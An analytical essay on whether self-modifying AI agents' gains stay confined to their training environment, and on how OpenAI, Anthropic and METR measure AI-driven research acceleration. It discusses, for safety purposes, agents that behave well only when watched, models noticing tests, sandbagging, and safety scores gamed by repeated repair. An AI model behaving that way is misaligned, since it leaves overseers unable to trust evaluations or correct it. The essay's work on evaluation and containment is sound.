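Self-modifying agents often improve a lot in the environment where they practise and little elsewhere. Although this is disappointing for anyone who wants a better agent, it might reassure people worried about the risks, because a developer could perhaps control what an agent becomes by controlling where it practises.

### The containment argument

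The argument starts with simple bookkeeping. After any number of self-modifications,

ability outside the environment = ability outside at the start + the part of the gains that transfers

If every gain is task fitting, the last term is zero, and the agent is no more dangerous outside its environment than before it began modifying itself. There are also some facts an agent cannot learn by computation alone, such as which software a power station runs. A developer who lets an agent practise only on formal proofs, and keeps other information from it, would therefore seem to have bounded both its abilities elsewhere and its knowledge.

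AlphaZero comes close to the ideal case, since training in one game left it unable to do anything else. But its network started with random weights, whereas a language model starts with knowledge from much of what people have written. Restricting the model's later practice does not remove that knowledge, so for such an agent the argument bounds only the increase in danger, and only if the gains do not transfer.

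### Where the bound fails

A self-modifying agent's improvements may well transfer to other environments, because developers usually want them to. An environment varied enough to make practice useful may also be varied enough for the agent to learn a general method, and nobody knows how much variety is safe. Small transformers needed thousands of tasks before they generalized, but Gaspard's learning rule picked up something general from 16 artificial games, and HyperAgents did so from a single card battle.

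Limiting the information an agent receives does not solve this problem. The maps of the 100 old mazes take about 5,200 bits, more than the 4,500 bits of the better planner, and the agent could have found that planner without any maps, given enough computing time. A limit low enough to keep out a list of passwords would not stop the agent from finding a better way to search. The limit still has some value, because a sealed agent with an excellent planner would not know the passwords. But once someone connects it to a network, an agent that has become better at learning will pick up such facts faster than its predecessor would have.

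A second difficulty is that a narrow cache can be dangerous wherever it applies. If the 100 mazes are the floor plans of 100 banks, the successor with the route table is the one to worry about, even though it gets no credit under Chollet's definition and almost none under universal intelligence, neither of which measures danger. Software makes the problem worse because the same program runs on many machines, so a stored way to break into one copy may work on all of them. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, calls the risk that today's AI poses to computer security undeniable, but finds less direct evidence for self-improvement. An agent can add to the security risk without improving in general.

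Finally, the argument relies on negative test results, which are the weakest kind. A developer tests the successor on something outside its environment, sees no gain, and concludes that the gains were task fitting. But the successor may have an ability that the test did not bring out. For instance, a different harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without any change to its weights. Rare successes are also easy to miss. If the successor can do something dangerous on one attempt in 50, a tester who makes 20 attempts will probably not see it, but users who make 500 almost certainly will. Some models may also deliberately underperform. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's model, has a section on this and another on elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do.

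Restricting the environment therefore works best for a system that starts out knowing little and stays within one formal domain. For an agent built on a language model, it is one of several safeguards, and the agent's failure on a transfer test is a poor reason to remove the others.

### Good behaviour can be task fitting too

Suppose the maze agent must not break through walls, and the tester checks this with cameras in the 100 old mazes. One successor learns to leave walls alone, while another learns to do so only when there is a camera. Both have a perfect record in the old mazes, so selecting on that record does not favor the first.

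The second successor has picked up a regularity of its environment, without necessarily plotting anything, as a successor does when it learns that the exit is always in the east wall. Language models can pick up such regularities too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that recent models often consider whether they are being tested.

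A self-modifying agent can memorize good behaviour as well as skill, but the two fail differently. An agent that has memorized a route through one maze gets stuck at a wall in a different one, which is harmless and easy to notice. When memorized restraint does not fit a new situation, however, the agent keeps all its abilities and acts without restraint. The worst case is a successor whose skill transfers to new situations but whose good behaviour does not, and a developer who tests skill on new tasks but behaviour only on old ones would miss it.

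Repairs can have the same defect, as when KataGo learned to handle one ring attack and then lost to the next. If a developer trains away each failure that a safety test reveals, the score on that test will improve whether or not the agent becomes safer. People in the field call this "Goodharting", after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) has a section on this risk in its discussion of how the company monitors training. One remedy is to hold some safety tests out of both selection and repair. A test is no longer held out once a developer has used a failure on it to fix the agent.

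### Which changes need evidence of transfer

Someone deciding whether to trust a successor with new work should assume that its gains are task fitting until it does well on held-out tasks. But when deciding how tightly to contain it, they should assume that the gains transfer, and want strong evidence before relaxing containment.

Some changes don't need that evidence. If the agent will face the old mazes again, a route table needs only a check that the routes work and a note of which mazes they belong to. A stored list of a database's column names needs the same check and note, plus a date after which the agent should look again.

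Changes to the weights, the search method or the improver affect every later task and often every later successor, so it makes sense to test both behaviour and skill in environments that the improver has never used. A change that gives the agent new tools, data or network access alters its environment, so earlier test results may no longer describe what the agent can do there. Such a change should require new permission as well as new tests. The agent should not be able to edit the gate that accepts its changes.

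If two versions of an agent each solve about half their tasks and are tested on separate sets, a tester needs about 4,400 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points. Few developers could run that many for every edit. They could use a quicker test to decide whether to accept each edit, and run the full transfer tests on the accumulated result before the successor gets new work or starts making the next improvements.

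Agreeing on such conditions may be harder than running the tests. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. The suggestions ranged from reducing weaknesses in computer security to deeply understanding how to align advanced systems with what is good for humanity. Conitzer attributes this range to the participants imagining quite different outcomes.

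### Who should hold the tests

An improver that can see the tests can fit itself to them. A team that redesigns the improver after each score on a hidden benchmark is also selecting for performance on that benchmark, only more slowly. Someone independent of the team should therefore hold the tests and limit how much they report back.

Outside evaluators often cannot reach the systems that matter, because a company may use a successor internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside the company and test its safety claims. monika_j and Hobbhahn have announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

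The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release remain necessary but cannot be the main means of control, a role it assigns to staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorization. The argument is stronger for a self-modifying agent, because one version's test results may not hold for the next.

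### OpenAI's self-improvement evaluations

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the lower, "High", if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. In its 2025 evaluations, OpenAI had models reproduce its engineers' code changes, enter old Kaggle competitions, and diagnose problems that had delayed its research.

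High scores on some of these tests could reflect task fitting rather than capability. Old competitions are public, so a model's training data may include descriptions of the winning solutions. OpenAI's internal code and research problems are better hidden, but they come from one company, and a model might get very good at that company's way of doing things without getting much better at research. Automatic grading can add to the problem. When the nonprofit evaluator METR (2025) had an agent do a small set of real software tasks, the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

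A test can also miss a real gain if the harness limits the model or the tasks leave out the part of research where the model has improved. The criterion of a generation in a fifth of the time avoids some of this because it is based on finished models rather than test tasks. But somebody still has to decide what counts as a generation, probably using benchmarks. And if the criterion requires several months of progress at that speed, the company will learn that it has met the criterion well after the acceleration began.

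### Anthropic's AI research threshold

Anthropic's threshold is also about the pace of progress. The company's July 2026 policy sets two conditions, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic must observe or expect capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating that research, not from more computing power or other inputs.

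Anthropic's published evidence of its own speed-up includes measures of different things. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware describes a recurring internal test in which each new model tries to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. That is a striking improvement, but at a task that is a small part of what researchers do. A company can also fit its models to a recurring test without meaning to.

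Staff surveys are not much better. Anthropic used one to support its February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked substantial acceleration short of full automation.

By August the risk had shifted towards missing a real gain. Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident in that judgement than before because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, leaving better models little room to score higher (Benzinga, 2026).

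The private version of the report gave a less certain estimate than the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it put the speed-up just below two and described this figure as more likely too high than too low, but still treated a true figure above two as plausible. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The measurement is too uncertain to distinguish a model at 1.97 from one at 2.03, so it would be a mistake to let safeguards depend on which side of two the estimate falls.

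### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR also published its own estimate on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied internal data at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

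The main public evidence is an index, AECI, that combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. It is Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. The estimates depend heavily on the analysis:

| Estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
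| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The range is wide because, as Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*, no measure of AI capability has equal units like the degrees on a thermometer. Going from 50% to 75% on a test halves the errors, and so does going from 98% to 99%. Whether the two steps are equally large depends on how we space the tasks by difficulty, and changing METR's assumption about this spacing moves the estimate anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9.

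METR could be mistaking task fitting for capability in the benchmark part of its estimate, because the index covers tasks with clear answers, which are also the easiest to train on. METR considers a version of this problem when explaining the lower figure of 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's two explanations are that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. In the second case, other companies' task fitting would make Anthropic's real gain look smaller than it is.

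Saturation could hide part of a real gain here too, and METR lists it among the ways its estimate could be wrong. METR's own tests have the same problem. Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR published an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

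It also matters whether progress has sped up or just jumped once. A single jump might come from one unusually large model and need not happen again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well, which would still be an acceleration, though a smaller one.

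Stronger evidence exists, but outsiders cannot see it. METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. According to Mowshowitz, METR had access to measurements from several stages of training as well as benchmark scores. Such measurements might show whether the gains extend beyond the kinds of task in the index, which a reader would need to know to rule out task fitting. But many of the redacted items had several plausible interpretations, so publishing them might not settle the question.

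The cause of the acceleration is even less certain than its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. Even if the gain is real and AI caused most of it, people may still be directing the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers reported early signs of such contributions.

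### What task fitting implies for rapid self-improvement

Sceptics can point out that the measured acceleration is concentrated on tasks that developers train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of progress. Progress had accelerated on three, all centred on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. It had not accelerated on the fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to write working code without outside tools, a setup that developers had not focused their training on. Industry-wide task fitting would produce this pattern. The evidence is limited, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before the acceleration.

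A sceptic can add that such gains, like the maze agent's route table, need not compound. If AI progress is mostly like this, each new field needs its own practice and checkable tasks, and many fields have few such tasks. Some also need information that only becomes available over time. As Conitzer notes, even Anthropic's essay on self-improvement concedes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

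People who expect rapid self-improvement can accept nearly all of this and use it to support their own view. Much of AI research consists of programming and experiments with measurable results, the kinds of work at which these agents have improved. An agent that has become good only at AI research has fitted the one environment where being good produces better agents. Even if it can do nothing but improve training methods, it may find one that makes its successor better at law and medicine too. The first agent would then matter enormously, even though the usual tests would show a specialist with poor transfer.

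Cotra's calculation suggests how strong the effect might already be. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If compute supplied between a third and a half of the old progress and keeps growing as before, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Discovering methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight,

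rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With computing power unchanged, discovering methods three times as fast requires nine times the labour. Cotra puts the increase in labour at four to nine times, allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The two figures roughly agree, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra's inputs are rough. If the speed-up compounds, superintelligence arrives within a year in Cotra's simplest extrapolation.

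The same calculation provides the best test of which side is right. Because ideas get harder to find, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. If the agents had only memorized tricks for last year's research problems, those tricks would become less useful and progress would fall back towards its old rate. If the pace holds or increases while the research problems change, the agents must be getting better at research, however narrow they are otherwise.

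A year of faster progress at Anthropic is some evidence of that, but the part outsiders can check relies on benchmarks that may be too similar to the training. Acceleration on tests like WeirdML V2 that developers have not trained for would be more informative. So would a larger version of Srikanth and colleagues' inconclusive ignition test, in which an old and a new system would tackle the same unfamiliar research problems with equal computing power.
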